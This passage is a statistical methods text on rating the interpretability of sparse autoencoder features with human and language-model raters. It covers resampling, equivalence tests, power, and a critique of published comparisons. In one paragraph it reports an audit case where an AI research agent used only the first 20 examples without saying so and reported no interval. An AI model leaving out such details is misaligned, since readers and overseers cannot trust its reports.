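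The team can instead assume values for $\sigma_{RM}$. Suppose three raters each do one trial on 100 features from each autoencoder. The 95% margin around the observed difference is 9.5 points if raters have no leanings, 12.4 points if $\sigma_{RM}$ is 0.05 and 18.6 points if it is 0.10. An observed difference of 15 points would be significant in the first two cases but not in the third. The paper should then report each rater's difference separately and limit its main claim to these three people. With five raters, the team can fit a mixed model with Kenward-Roger degrees of freedom, but its estimate of $\sigma_{RM}$ is still rough.

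### Resampling features and raters

The bootstrap estimates a standard error by drawing new datasets from the observed one. For two random factors, each repetition works as follows.

1. Draw 100 features of A at random from the 100 in the study, with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
2. Draw ten raters from the ten in the study in the same way.
3. Count each answer as often as its feature was drawn times as often as its rater was drawn, and calculate the difference between the methods.

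After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval. Resampling only the features would treat the raters as fixed, and resampling individual answers would wrongly treat all answers as independent.

The two-way bootstrap somewhat overestimates the standard error when each rater judges each feature once. Trial noise enters through resampling features, resampling raters and the combination of the two, so the bootstrap counts it about three times. In the example with ten raters and 100 features per method, the bootstrap standard error is about 5.2 points, compared with 4.9 for min F′ and 4.6 for the variance formula.

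With few raters, the bootstrap can instead give intervals that are too narrow. Resampling $R$ raters multiplies the estimated variance between them by $(R-1)/R$, so with three raters the estimate is a third too low. One draw in nine would also contain the same rater three times. In the design with 14 groups, the team should resample whole groups, since each rater rated only one group's features. This interval is about an eighth narrower than the t-test's, so the t-test is the better choice there.

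### Comparing more than two methods

The Bonferroni correction used for planning is valid for any set of tests but stricter than necessary. Holm's version compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. If three comparisons give p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.040, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, because the threshold is 0.017 for all three. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050, so all three comparisons are significant, and the overall risk of a false positive is still at most 5%.

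Steen and Markert used Tukey's method, which is designed for comparing all pairs. With nine methods and a large sample, Tukey's multiplier for the standard error is 3.10, and Bonferroni's is 3.20. Both corrections also give wider confidence intervals, which Holm's procedure does not directly provide.

A team preserves more power by testing fewer comparisons. Comparing every pair of nine methods takes 36 tests, but comparing one new method with eight existing ones takes only eight. The team should name these comparisons before collecting data. Its correction should also count tests on other layers or rating tasks if a significant result in any of them would support the same claim. None of these corrections fixes a standard error that ignores variation across features or raters.

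### Showing that two methods are about equal

To show that two methods are about equally interpretable, a team can use an equivalence test. A non-significant difference isn't enough, because a small study would usually find one even if the methods differed. The team first sets a margin within which a difference would not matter, here 10 points. It then tests whether the data rule out an advantage of 10 points or more for A, and whether they rule out one for B. If both one-sided tests are significant at the 5% level, the team can treat the methods as equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10.

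With a standard error of 2.8 points, the 90% interval extends 4.6 points in each direction, so the observed difference has to be smaller than about 5.4 points. The table gives the chance of demonstrating equivalence with three of the designs discussed so far.

| Design | Standard error (points) | If the methods are exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 350 features per method, 42 raters | 2.8 | 94% |
| 100 features per method, 10 raters, 15 trials per feature | 4.4 | 46% |
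| 30 features per method, one verdict each | 12.3 | 0% |

The smallest design can't show equivalence because its 90% interval is 40 points wide and would have to fit between −10 and 10. With the largest design, the chance of showing equivalence drops from 94% if the methods are exactly equal to 80% if the true difference is 3 points. A study meant to show equivalence therefore needs more data than a calculation that assumes exactly equal methods would give.

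The 90% interval for B's hypothetical 7-point advantage runs from 2.4 to 11.6. B is better, but its advantage may or may not reach the 10 points that would justify the switch. To decide whether to switch, the team needs only the one-sided test against a 10-point advantage for B.

Leaving the raters out of the analysis makes equivalence too easy to show. Suppose five raters share the trials for 858 features per method, and method B is truly 10 points better. An analysis that ignores raters' leanings would declare the methods equivalent about 22% of the time instead of 5%.

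### What to report

In an informal survey of 150 articles from one psycholinguistics journal, Barr and colleagues found 20 that used a mixed model. Six of the 20 gave no information about the model's random effects. A phrase such as "a mixed model with random effects for raters and features" is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the model allowed the difference between methods to vary from rater to rater.

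For the illustrative study, a sufficient report could read: "B scored 7 points higher than A (95% interval 0.9 to 13.1, t-test on 14 group differences). We drew 350 live features at random from one training run of each method. Forty-two raters in 14 groups did 50 trials each, with three raters per feature. The estimated standard deviations were 0.25 between features, 0.05 for raters' leanings and 0.41 for single trials." Another team needs the three standard deviations to calculate a sample size for a different design. They should be on the accuracy scale, even if the main model is logistic, because the planning formulas don't work with standard deviations in log-odds.

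The report should also give the model formula, the method used for p-values, the number of excluded raters and every simplification made to the model after a failed fit. Barr and colleagues want researchers to state in plain words what a simplification assumes. For example, a team that drops the raters' slope would write that it assumes B's advantage is the same for every rater.

Matuschek and colleagues ask researchers to publish their data and code so that readers can check whether leaving out a random effect was justified. For a rating study, the most useful file has one row per trial. Each row gives the method, the answer, the trial's position in the session, and anonymous labels for the rater, group, feature, training run and set of examples. Excluded trials should stay in the file, with the reason they were excluded. Readers can't estimate raters' leanings if the file contains only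 averages per feature.

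## Reading the result of a small study

Most published comparisons have less data than the designs in the previous sections. When method B outscores method A in one of them, a reader can often use the sample size and a few assumptions to estimate roughly how likely it is that B is really better, and by how much.

### How often the worse method scores higher

Suppose each feature in the illustrative study gets ten trials, and set aside raters' leanings for the moment. The standard error of the observed difference is then

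$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{F}\left(0.0625 + \frac{0.165}{10}\right)} = \sqrt{\frac{0.158}{F}}$$

or 7.3 percentage points with 30 features per method. If B is truly better by $\delta$, A still scores higher whenever chance favours A by more than $\delta$. The probability of this is $\Phi(-\delta/\text{SE})$, where SE is the standard error.

| Features per method | Standard error (points) | True gap of 2 points | True gap of 5 points | True gap of 10 points |
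|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.3 | 39% | 25% | 8% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 31% | 10% | under 1% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 16% | under 1% | under 0.1% |

If two methods differ by 2 points, a study with 30 features per method is only slightly better than a coin toss at picking the better one. If they differ by 5 points, two teams that each rated 30 features per method would disagree about the winner 37% of the time, even if neither made a mistake. Reducing the chance of picking the worse method to 5% takes about 170 features per method for a 5-point gap and about 1,070 for a 2-point gap.

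Raters' leanings hardly change the first row but can greatly change the last. If only three raters share the trials and $\sigma_{RM}$ is 0.05, the chance of reversing a 5-point gap rises from 25% to 27% with 30 features, and from under 1% to about 14% with 400 features.

### Ranking several methods

Ranking five methods implies ten pairwise claims, and one wrong claim is enough to make the order wrong. The next table shows how quickly the risk of error accumulates. In the third column, one method is 5 points better than the other four, which are equally good. In the last column, each method is 5 points better than the next, so the best and worst are 20 points apart.

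| Features per method | The better of two methods scores higher | The best of five comes first | All five are in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 49% | 24% |
| 100 | 90% | 73% | 62% |
| 400 | over 99% | 98% | 98% |

With 30 features, the best of the five methods ranks first only about half of the time, because any of the other four can score higher by chance.

Rankings also make methods look more different than they are. If all five methods were equally good, the top score would still be about 12 points above the bottom one on average with 30 features per method, and 6.5 points above it with 100. With 30 features, the top score would be about 6 points too high, because the top method is usually the one that had the luckiest draw of features. A reader can compare the spread in a published table with the spread that equal methods would produce. If the two are similar, the ranking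 is very weak evidence of which methods are better.

### Sign errors and magnitude errors

Significance does not fully protect against these problems. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two ways a significant result can mislead. A sign error is a significant difference in the wrong direction. The magnitude error is the average factor by which significant results exaggerate the true difference.

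With 30 features per method and ten trials each, a difference has to exceed $1.96 \times 7.3$, or about 14 points, to be significant. If the true gap is 5 points, about 11% of studies will find a significant difference. The gap observed in those studies averages 17.6 points, about 3.5 times the true gap, and in 4% of them the worse method scores higher.

| True gap | Features per method | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
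|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 30 | 11% | 4% | 3.5 times |
| 5 points | 100 | 24% | under 1% | 2.0 times |
| 5 points | 400 | 71% | under 0.1% | 1.2 times |
| 2 points | 30 | 6% | 22% | 8.6 times |
| 2 points | 100 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 2 points | 400 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |

The exaggeration comes from looking only at significant results. The average estimate across all studies, significant or not, would be correct, but journals favour significant ones.

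To use this table, a reader needs a plausible value for the true gap from a source other than the study itself. Power calculated from the observed difference only restates the p-value. For example, a difference exactly at the significance threshold gives a power of 50%, whatever the sample size.

A reader who has some idea of how much similar methods usually differ can also correct the estimate. Suppose that true differences between similar autoencoders scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau = 3$ points, which is an assumption. If both this scatter and the error are normally distributed, the best estimate of the true difference is

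$$\text{observed difference} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

If B wins by 15 points in a study with 30 features, the result is significant, but the best estimate of B's advantage is only 2.2 points, and there is a 21% chance that A is really better. If B wins by 5 points in a study with 400 features, the best estimate is 3.5 points and the chance that A is better is 2%, so this smaller lead is much stronger evidence that B is better. Someone who expects larger differences between methods would choose a larger $\tau$ and reduce the observed lead by less.

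### A nearly significant advantage

The human study in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* is among the most carefully analysed comparisons of autoencoder types. A Gated autoencoder determines separately which features are active and how strongly. The paper's main result is that Gated autoencoders need about half as many active features as standard ones to reconstruct the model's activations comparably well. The human study checked whether the features still made sense to people.

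Five raters judged features from autoencoders trained on the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged features from autoencoders trained on Gemma-7B. Across the 171 pairs of ratings, the Gated features scored 0.13 higher on the scale from 0 to 2 (p = 0.060).

This p-value comes from a one-sided test, which asks only whether Gated features are better. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The 90% interval of 0 to 0.26 implies a standard error of 0.079, so the smallest difference that a two-sided test would detect with 80% power is

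$$2.80 \times 0.079 \approx 0.22$$

That is equivalent to one feature in nine changing from No to Yes. To detect a true difference of 0.13, the researchers would have needed about

$$171 \times \left(\frac{0.22}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 500$$

pairs, or about 390 for a one-sided test. Even if the true advantage is exactly the 0.13 they observed, a repeat of the same size would reach two-sided significance only 38% of the time.

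The researchers also report the two language models separately.

| Language model | Pairs | 90% interval for the advantage | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| both | 171 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |

The intervals have almost the same midpoint, and the p-values in the first two rows are higher because each of those rows has about half of the data. A reader who saw only those two rows might wrongly conclude that two studies had failed to find an effect. A further test found no evidence that the advantage differs between the language models (p = 0.95), but this test is weak. Based on the intervals, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.44 or more, which is more than three times the advantage itself.

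Treating the 171 pairs as independent ignores that each rater contributed many of them. This probably matters little here. If leanings varied between raters with a standard deviation of 5% of the scale, and twelve different people took part, the standard error would rise from 0.079 to about 0.09 and the interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.28.

The interval's lower end is at zero, so Gated features are unlikely to be noticeably worse. Its upper end is equivalent to one feature in eight changing from No to Yes, so they could be a good deal better. The researchers conclude that Gated features are "at least comparable", which fits the data well. The abstract's phrase "similarly interpretable" fits less well, because it also suggests that Gated features are not much better.

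### What "similarly interpretable" can exclude

A few months later, many of the same researchers introduced JumpReLU autoencoders, which set a feature's activation to zero unless it passes a threshold learned for that feature. In *Jumping Ahead*, they compared them with Gated autoencoders and with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. From the five raters' 135 ratings per type, the researchers concluded that the three types are similarly interpretable, so better reconstruction does not make features harder to interpret.

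They gave a 95% interval for the share of each answer, treating the ratings as independent. If half of the answers for one type are Yes, the margin around that share is about 8 points. Readers who compare two types need the margin for the difference, which is larger:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{135}} \approx 0.12$$

Even if two types had received the same number of Yes answers, one could still have a true share up to 12 points higher than the other. If the five raters' tendencies to answer Yes differed by 5 points, the margin would be about 13 points. The study had 80% power to detect a true difference of 17 points. It can rule out that JumpReLU features are far less interpretable than the others, but it could easily have missed a loss of 5 points. To exclude a difference of 5 points between two types with equal observed shares, the study would have needed about 770 ratings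 per type.

If paired ratings vary as much as they did in the earlier Gated study, 135 pairs can detect a difference of about 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 2. That is nearly twice the advantage that Gated features had over the standard type. JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders all screen out weak activations, which makes them more similar to one another than to the standard type. The true differences between them may therefore be even smaller, and the later study had fewer pairs with which to detect them.

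*Jumping Ahead* also includes an automated comparison that used 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. Average scores differed slightly between the types, by amounts too small for the human study to have confirmed or refuted.

Recent human comparisons vary widely in the size of the differences they can rule out. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, only four of the raters were people. If people's leanings have a standard deviation of 5 points, the variation among four raters alone gives a 95% margin of about 7 points for the difference between two methods, and adding features would not reduce it.

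Colin and colleagues' 2026 study of vision models is much more precise. It has 1,677 trials per model and an accuracy of about 80%. If the spread between features matches the earlier estimate from Zimmermann and colleagues' data and raters have no leanings, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.5 points. The study can then detect a difference of about 4 points, and a true 2-point gap would appear reversed less than 10% of the time. If two models have similar scores, a reader can conclude that any difference between them on this test is small. This precision does not remove the bias that the study's control experiment revealed.

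### Gaps large enough for a small sample

A small study can detect a gap as large as the one in *Sparse Feature Circuits* between random neurons (32.6 out of 100) and random autoencoder features (52.8). Under the assumptions of the illustrative study, testing 30 features per method with ten trials each gives 79% power to detect this gap. The worse method would score higher in only about 0.3% of such studies.

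The paper gives these averages without intervals, so a reader has to assume how much the ratings vary. Suppose each average covers 30 features, the number in the paper's groups of circuit features, and feature scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of a difference is then

$$30 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{30}} \approx 7.7$$

points, and the gap of 20.2 is 2.6 standard errors. It would remain significant with any standard deviation below about 40, so the conclusion that autoencoder features are more interpretable than neurons does not depend much on the assumption.

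The paper also states that features from its circuits are more interpretable than random features. This holds for the circuit whose features averaged 81.5. Features in the other circuit averaged 62.3, which is 9.5 points higher than random features. That difference is only 1.2 standard errors under the same assumptions, so it could well be due to chance. The three groups of neurons averaged 30.2, 32.6 and 36.0, which are too close to rank.

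Kissane and colleagues show how a ranking can be mostly noise even when some differences are real. Their main results compare the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, but a comparison of 12 methods with 30 features each would have the same problem. The layers' shares of interpretable features were up to 37 percentage points apart, but the expected spread would be about 24 points even if all 12 layers had a true share of 80%.

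A chi-square test on all 12 shares gives p ≈ 0.001, so the layers differ, but it is much harder to say which ones. The largest gap, 29 of 30 features interpretable in one layer against 18 of 30 in another, has a p-value of 0.001 in Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts. With 66 possible pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0008, so even this gap falls just short of significance. Layers 8 and 11 have the lowest shares and differ by a single feature.

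The same data also allow something closer to a comparison of methods, because the autoencoders for layers 5 and 7 have 49,152 features, twice as many as the others. Raters judged 45 of 60 features from these two layers interpretable (75%), compared with 243 of 300 from the other ten (81%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 18 points worse to 6 points better for the larger autoencoders. Rating more features from the same autoencoders would narrow this interval, but it could not show whether size or layer caused any difference, because the two changed together.

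### The case for small expert studies

Small studies can still be useful. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate computer-generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) argue that researchers focus too much on selecting the best model rather than describing how good a model is. A small study by experts is poorly suited to selecting the best of several similar methods, but it can describe one method fairly well. Kissane and colleagues found 24 of 30 features interpretable in one layer, which gives a 95% interval of 61% to 92%. That is enough to conclude that most of the layer's live features made sense to these two raters.

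Small studies can also catch large failures. Training can improve an autoencoder's reconstruction while making its features meaningless to people, and researchers who propose a new method want to know early if that has happened. With 30 features per method and ten trials per feature, a drop of 30 points would be significant in about 98% of studies. A team that only wants to rule out a drop that large doesn't need to test 400 features.

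Experts may also add less noise than other raters, because they know what a feature is supposed to be and some features are hard to recognise without technical knowledge. For example, an ordinary online worker could hardly make the judgements that Kissane and colleagues made. They looked at 20 strongly activating examples of each feature, some weaker ones, and the feature's effect on the model's output, and counted the feature as interpretable only if the pattern was clear throughout.

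How much this helps depends on the number of ratings per feature. The next table shows the chance that the worse method scores higher when the true gap is 5 points and the team rates 30 features per method.

| Trial noise | One trial per feature | Ten trials per feature |
|---|---|---|
| as in the illustrative study | 34% | 25% |
| half the variance | 31% | 23% |
| none | 22% | 22% |

Rater expertise matters most when each feature gets one rating, as in both studies of Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. But even if raters never made a mistake, the worse method would score higher in 22% of studies, because the raters would still have judged only 30 features from each method.

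Experts can also overlook the same things. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that its raters, machine learning researchers from the online community of a training programme, often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. A method that finds many grammatical features could score lower as a result, and more raters from the same community would probably make the same mistake.

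The two studies of autoencoder types also spread their ratings over many training runs, a strength that isn't apparent from their sample sizes. The Gated study used a separate autoencoder of each type for each of 27 combinations of language model, layer and site, and *Jumping Ahead* used 27 autoencoders of each type. If averages differ between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier, this variation contributes about 0.8 points to the standard error, compared with 4.2 points in a study with one run per method.

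The Gated study also deserves credit for reporting an interval, naming its test and stating that it could not definitively determine which type was better. Anyone can calculate from the paper how large a difference the study could detect. A problem arises if others later cite "similarly interpretable" as an established fact and leave out the interval.

### How often researchers leave out the uncertainty

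Many interpretability results lack this information. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent check 30 interpretability research projects, including their code and data. Ten were human-written repositories, and AI research agents had produced the other 20. One checklist item required key results to have error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests, and an explanation of what variation these capture.

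Of the 30 projects, 80% failed this item, the highest failure rate of any consistency check. All 20 projects by AI agents failed it, compared with four of the ten by people. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), so the 80% figure mainly describes research by AI agents. For human researchers, the best estimate is 40%, but with only ten projects the 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. The team also selected these ten because they were well known or recent, so they may not represent the field.

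The checking agent ran three times on each project, and a single failure in any run counted as a failure. This rule could have inflated the failure rate, but a majority vote over the three runs also gave 80%. Human experts applied the same checklist and agreed with the agent in at least 90% of cases on most of the consistency items.

These projects mostly study circuits and other mechanisms, so the audit does not show how often comparisons with human raters lack a measure of uncertainty. The closest figure comes from Card and colleagues' survey of language-processing papers, where only 24% of human evaluations reported a significance test.

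In one case from the audit, an AI agent tested whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour of the full model and reported a correlation of 0.66 without an interval. When Bai and colleagues had the analysis repeated, the result was 0.72, and the audit recorded this as a failure to replicate. The first agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the repetition used the full dataset. With 20 examples, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.85. This interval includes 0.72, so the two results are compatible, and reporting it would have shown readers that the first result was only a rough estimate.

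## Adding language-model raters to a human sample

Language models have made ratings very cheap, which could make small samples less of a problem. Many comparisons of autoencoders now use a model to score the features and people only to check the model. For example, in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had thousands of features left after screening, too many to interpret by hand, so they used GPT-4o. Their new method scored 22.3% higher than the baseline autoencoders at the same sparsity.

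### One model is one rater

A team using a model as judge can test thousands of features with many trials on each, so two of the three terms in the variance formula shrink almost to zero. The raters' term, $2\sigma_{RM}^2/R$, does not shrink, because a single model counts as one rater. If the model's bias towards a method is about as large as a typical person's in the illustrative study ($\sigma_{RM} = 0.05$), the methods' scores would have to differ by about 14 points before that bias became an unlikely explanation for the difference, even if the model had scored every feature in both autoencoders.

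In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers prompted the language-model judge to start from the identity of the highlighted amino acids, which may explain why a simple rule that compared those identities did about as well as the judge. Such a judge would be biased towards a method whose features each respond to one amino acid, and the study's 5,640 trials would only make the biased ranking look more certain. Technical settings also affected the judge, whose accuracy on 20 control features rose from 17% to 97% when the researchers raised its output limit from 16 tokens to 512.

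Adding more models helps less than adding more people, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Paulo and Belrose's data, the scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had a correlation of 0.88 with each other, but only 0.77 and 0.84, respectively, with the human scores. After controlling for the human scores, the correlation between the two models is still 0.67, or about 0.5 after allowing for noise in the human scores. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models removes at most half of the error variance. These figures describe errors on single features, and nobody seems to have measured whether models also tend to be biased towards the same method.

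Using inexpensive language-model raters doesn't guarantee a large sample. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one compressed autoencoder was statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, but the comparison used only 25 features per autoencoder, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

### What automated scores depend on

Van der Ben and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of automated scores. In the common procedure they examined, one language model, the explainer, reads examples that activate a feature and describes the feature in a sentence or two. A second model, the scorer, then uses the description in one of four ways.

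- For simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature responds to new text, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- For detection, it decides which of 20 texts activate the feature, when ten do and ten don't.
- For fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- For purity, it rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the texts that express it also activate the feature most.

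The team changed one part of the procedure at a time. It used four text collections, five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 strongest examples, two explainers, and three paraphrases of each description. It also compared three autoencoder architectures. For each experiment, the team aimed for about 250 active features from autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M or Apertus-8B. Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

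The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. They call any value below 0.5 poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first and Apertus second.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
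| text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to most scores, but using new examples changed them almost completely. One feature received nearly identical descriptions about algebraic equations in all five draws, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

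Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance among the five things they changed. Draws had the largest share for simulation (50% on Pythia, 47% on Apertus) and purity (63%, 62%), and the text collection had the largest share for detection (60%, 46%). For fuzzing, the largest share was the text collection's on Pythia (48%) and wording's on Apertus (57%). Architecture accounted for 15% in detection on Apertus and 3% or less everywhere else. The paper's running text gives some different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia, but architecture's share is small in both versions. The percentages add up to 100 without any share for differences between features, so they don't show how much of the total variation in scores is due to architecture.

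The effect of the draw may be partly specific to this study. The mean simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, although the researchers describe mean scores as stable across most conditions. With about 240 features, chance differences between features would move such a mean by only about 0.02. The means of the five draws on Apertus ranked in the same order as on Pythia and had similar values. Something that affected all features at once must have caused this pattern, perhaps a random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100 examples. Scoring more features would not average out such an error.

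Detection's mean scores were stable, between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia, and its low reliability probably has a simpler cause, noise. Twenty independent judgements per feature would scatter the scores by 7 to 11 points, more than the observed standard deviation of 5 or 6 points. Noise alone could therefore explain why features changed rank from one draw to the next.

The paper's largest reported difference between architectures is $d = -0.44$, in simulation on Pythia, between a Matryoshka autoencoder (which learns nested sets of features) and a standard one. With about 250 features each, $d$ has a standard error of 0.09, so random sampling of features can't explain the difference. But the same two autoencoders differed by only 0.01 in fuzzing and 0.10 in purity.

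The published means imply an even larger effect in detection on Apertus, about 0.7. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of text, averaged 0.70 there, while the other two autoencoders averaged 0.62. But the BatchTopK autoencoder averaged only 0.62 in the experiment on explainers, although Gemini Flash wrote and scored the descriptions both times. A difference of this size is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better.

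Researchers often study the highest-scoring features more closely, and these also changed from one draw to another. Two random sets of ten from 240 features share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the top ten overlapped between draws no more than random sets would, on either language model. Overlap was also at chance level for detection on Apertus, and about twice chance for detection on Pythia and for purity on both models. Fuzzing was more consistent, but only two or three of its top ten appeared again. Rewording changed the top ten for detection much less, with about nine features staying the same.

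Some of these problems also affect human studies, where scores depend on the examples that raters see. The text collection also determines which features a team can test. Of the Pythia features, 258 had at least one activating example in the Pile, a large mixed collection, but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. Requiring ten examples cut the number of usable features by almost half.

The results for explainers and wording don't apply to intruder tests, because raters in those tests see only examples, not descriptions. The study also used one scorer and no human raters, so it can't show how much judges differ in their leanings.

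Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new draws and treating a score with an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as unreliable. This threshold is sensible for choosing individual features but too strict for comparing means. In the illustrative study, one trial per feature would give a coefficient of only 0.27, yet it is the most efficient design when features take no time or money to prepare. When comparing methods, it is more useful to check whether the difference between them stays the same from draw to draw.

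### How large the human checks are

Most papers that use a model as judge report how well it agrees with people on a small sample. In *C²R*, a study of a new training method, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators repeat the judge's task on 30 features. The features came from two methods at five sparsity levels, about three per combination. The annotators' scores correlated with those of the judge, GPT-5-mini, at 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. With 30 features, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest correlation runs from 0.35 to 0.81.

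The annotators and the judge also agreed on 97.3% of individual predictions. But the judge's mean scores for the two methods, 92.4% and 92.1%, differ by only 0.3 points. If disagreements were spread independently over 15 features per method, the check could not rule out a bias of about 3 points toward one method in the judge's scores, so it can't show that people would rank the methods the same way. Jin and colleagues conclude only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability, which doesn't depend on the ranking.

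In *From Input to Output*, two researchers rated 40 features, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's score. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ features is to transform it first:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

A correlation of 0.81 gives $z = 1.12$, with a standard error of 0.16 for 40 features. The interval for $z$ is 0.80 to 1.45, which corresponds to correlations of 0.67 to 0.90. This interval is slightly too narrow for a rank correlation. For the second researcher, the correlation interval is 0.61 to 0.88.

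These correlations may also be higher than they would be among all features, because the researchers deliberately included features with low, middle and high model scores. If this doubled the variance of the model's scores, a correlation of 0.65 among all features would appear as 0.77 in the sample. A second model judge scored the wider set of 250 features, and its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with the first judge's.

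Some human checks are much larger. For *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students checked 500 features per layer that GPT-4 had sorted into five types, and disagreed with 14% of its labels. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), a language model and a panel of three psychologists judged the same 723 candidate features. The model accepted 286 and the psychologists 138, with 103 in common. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is only 0.35. The model accepted about twice as many features as the psychologists, so it would greatly overstate the share of valid ones.

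Smaller checks can still measure agreement on single answers well. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested a judge on several outputs for each of 25 features. The judge assessed how a model's output changes when researchers amplify or suppress a feature. It matched the first annotator's labels 92% of the time, and the two annotators agreed on 93% of the outputs.

As with two human raters, a language model's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still be biased towards one method. To detect this bias, a team has to compare the gap between human and model scores for method A with the gap for method B. With 20 features per method and a correlation of 0.84, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the gaps is still about 9.5 points.

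### Correcting the model's mean

A human sample can do more than check the model. If people rate a random subset of the features that the model scored, the team can use their ratings to correct the model's mean. Suppose the model scores $N$ features from one method and people rate $n$ of them. Let $\bar{m}_N$ be the model's mean over all $N$ features, and $\bar{m}_n$ and $\bar{h}_n$ the model's and people's means over the subset. The corrected mean is

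$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{m}_N + (\bar{h}_n - \bar{m}_n)$$

For example, the model averages 0.58 over 1,000 features of method A. On the 40 features that people also rated, people average 0.66 and the model averages 0.60. The difference is 0.06, so the corrected mean is $0.58 + 0.06 = 0.64$. This is lower than the human average of 0.66 because the model's scores suggest that these 40 features were slightly easier than A's features in general.

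*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) attributes this approach, called prediction-powered inference, to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased at any sample size when the labels are yes-or-no. A less accurate model makes the estimate less precise, but even a very inaccurate one does not bias it.

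If the model agrees only loosely with people, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A weight $\lambda$ prevents this:

$$\hat{\mu}_\lambda = \bar{h}_n + \lambda(\bar{m}_N - \bar{m}_n)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the plain correction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the model. The best weight is $r\sigma_h/\sigma_m$, where $r$ is the correlation between human and model scores across features, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_m$ are their standard deviations. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a control variate. With the best weight, the variance is

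$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}_\lambda) = \sigma_h^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right)$$

With human ratings alone, the variance would be $\sigma_h^2/n$. With 40 human-rated features, 1,000 model-scored ones and a correlation of 0.84, the bracketed term is $0.294/40 + 0.706/1{,}000 \approx 0.0081$. This is about $1/124$, so the combined sample is as precise as 124 features rated by humans alone. The table shows how this equivalent sample size depends on the correlation, assuming that human and model scores have equal variance.

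| Correlation | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 31 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 53 |
| 0.65 | 56 | 67 |
| 0.84 | 115 | 124 |
| 0.90 | 172 | 180 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the plain correction gains nothing, and the best weight adds the equivalent of only 13 features. At 0.35, the correlation in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, the plain correction is worse than using the human ratings alone.

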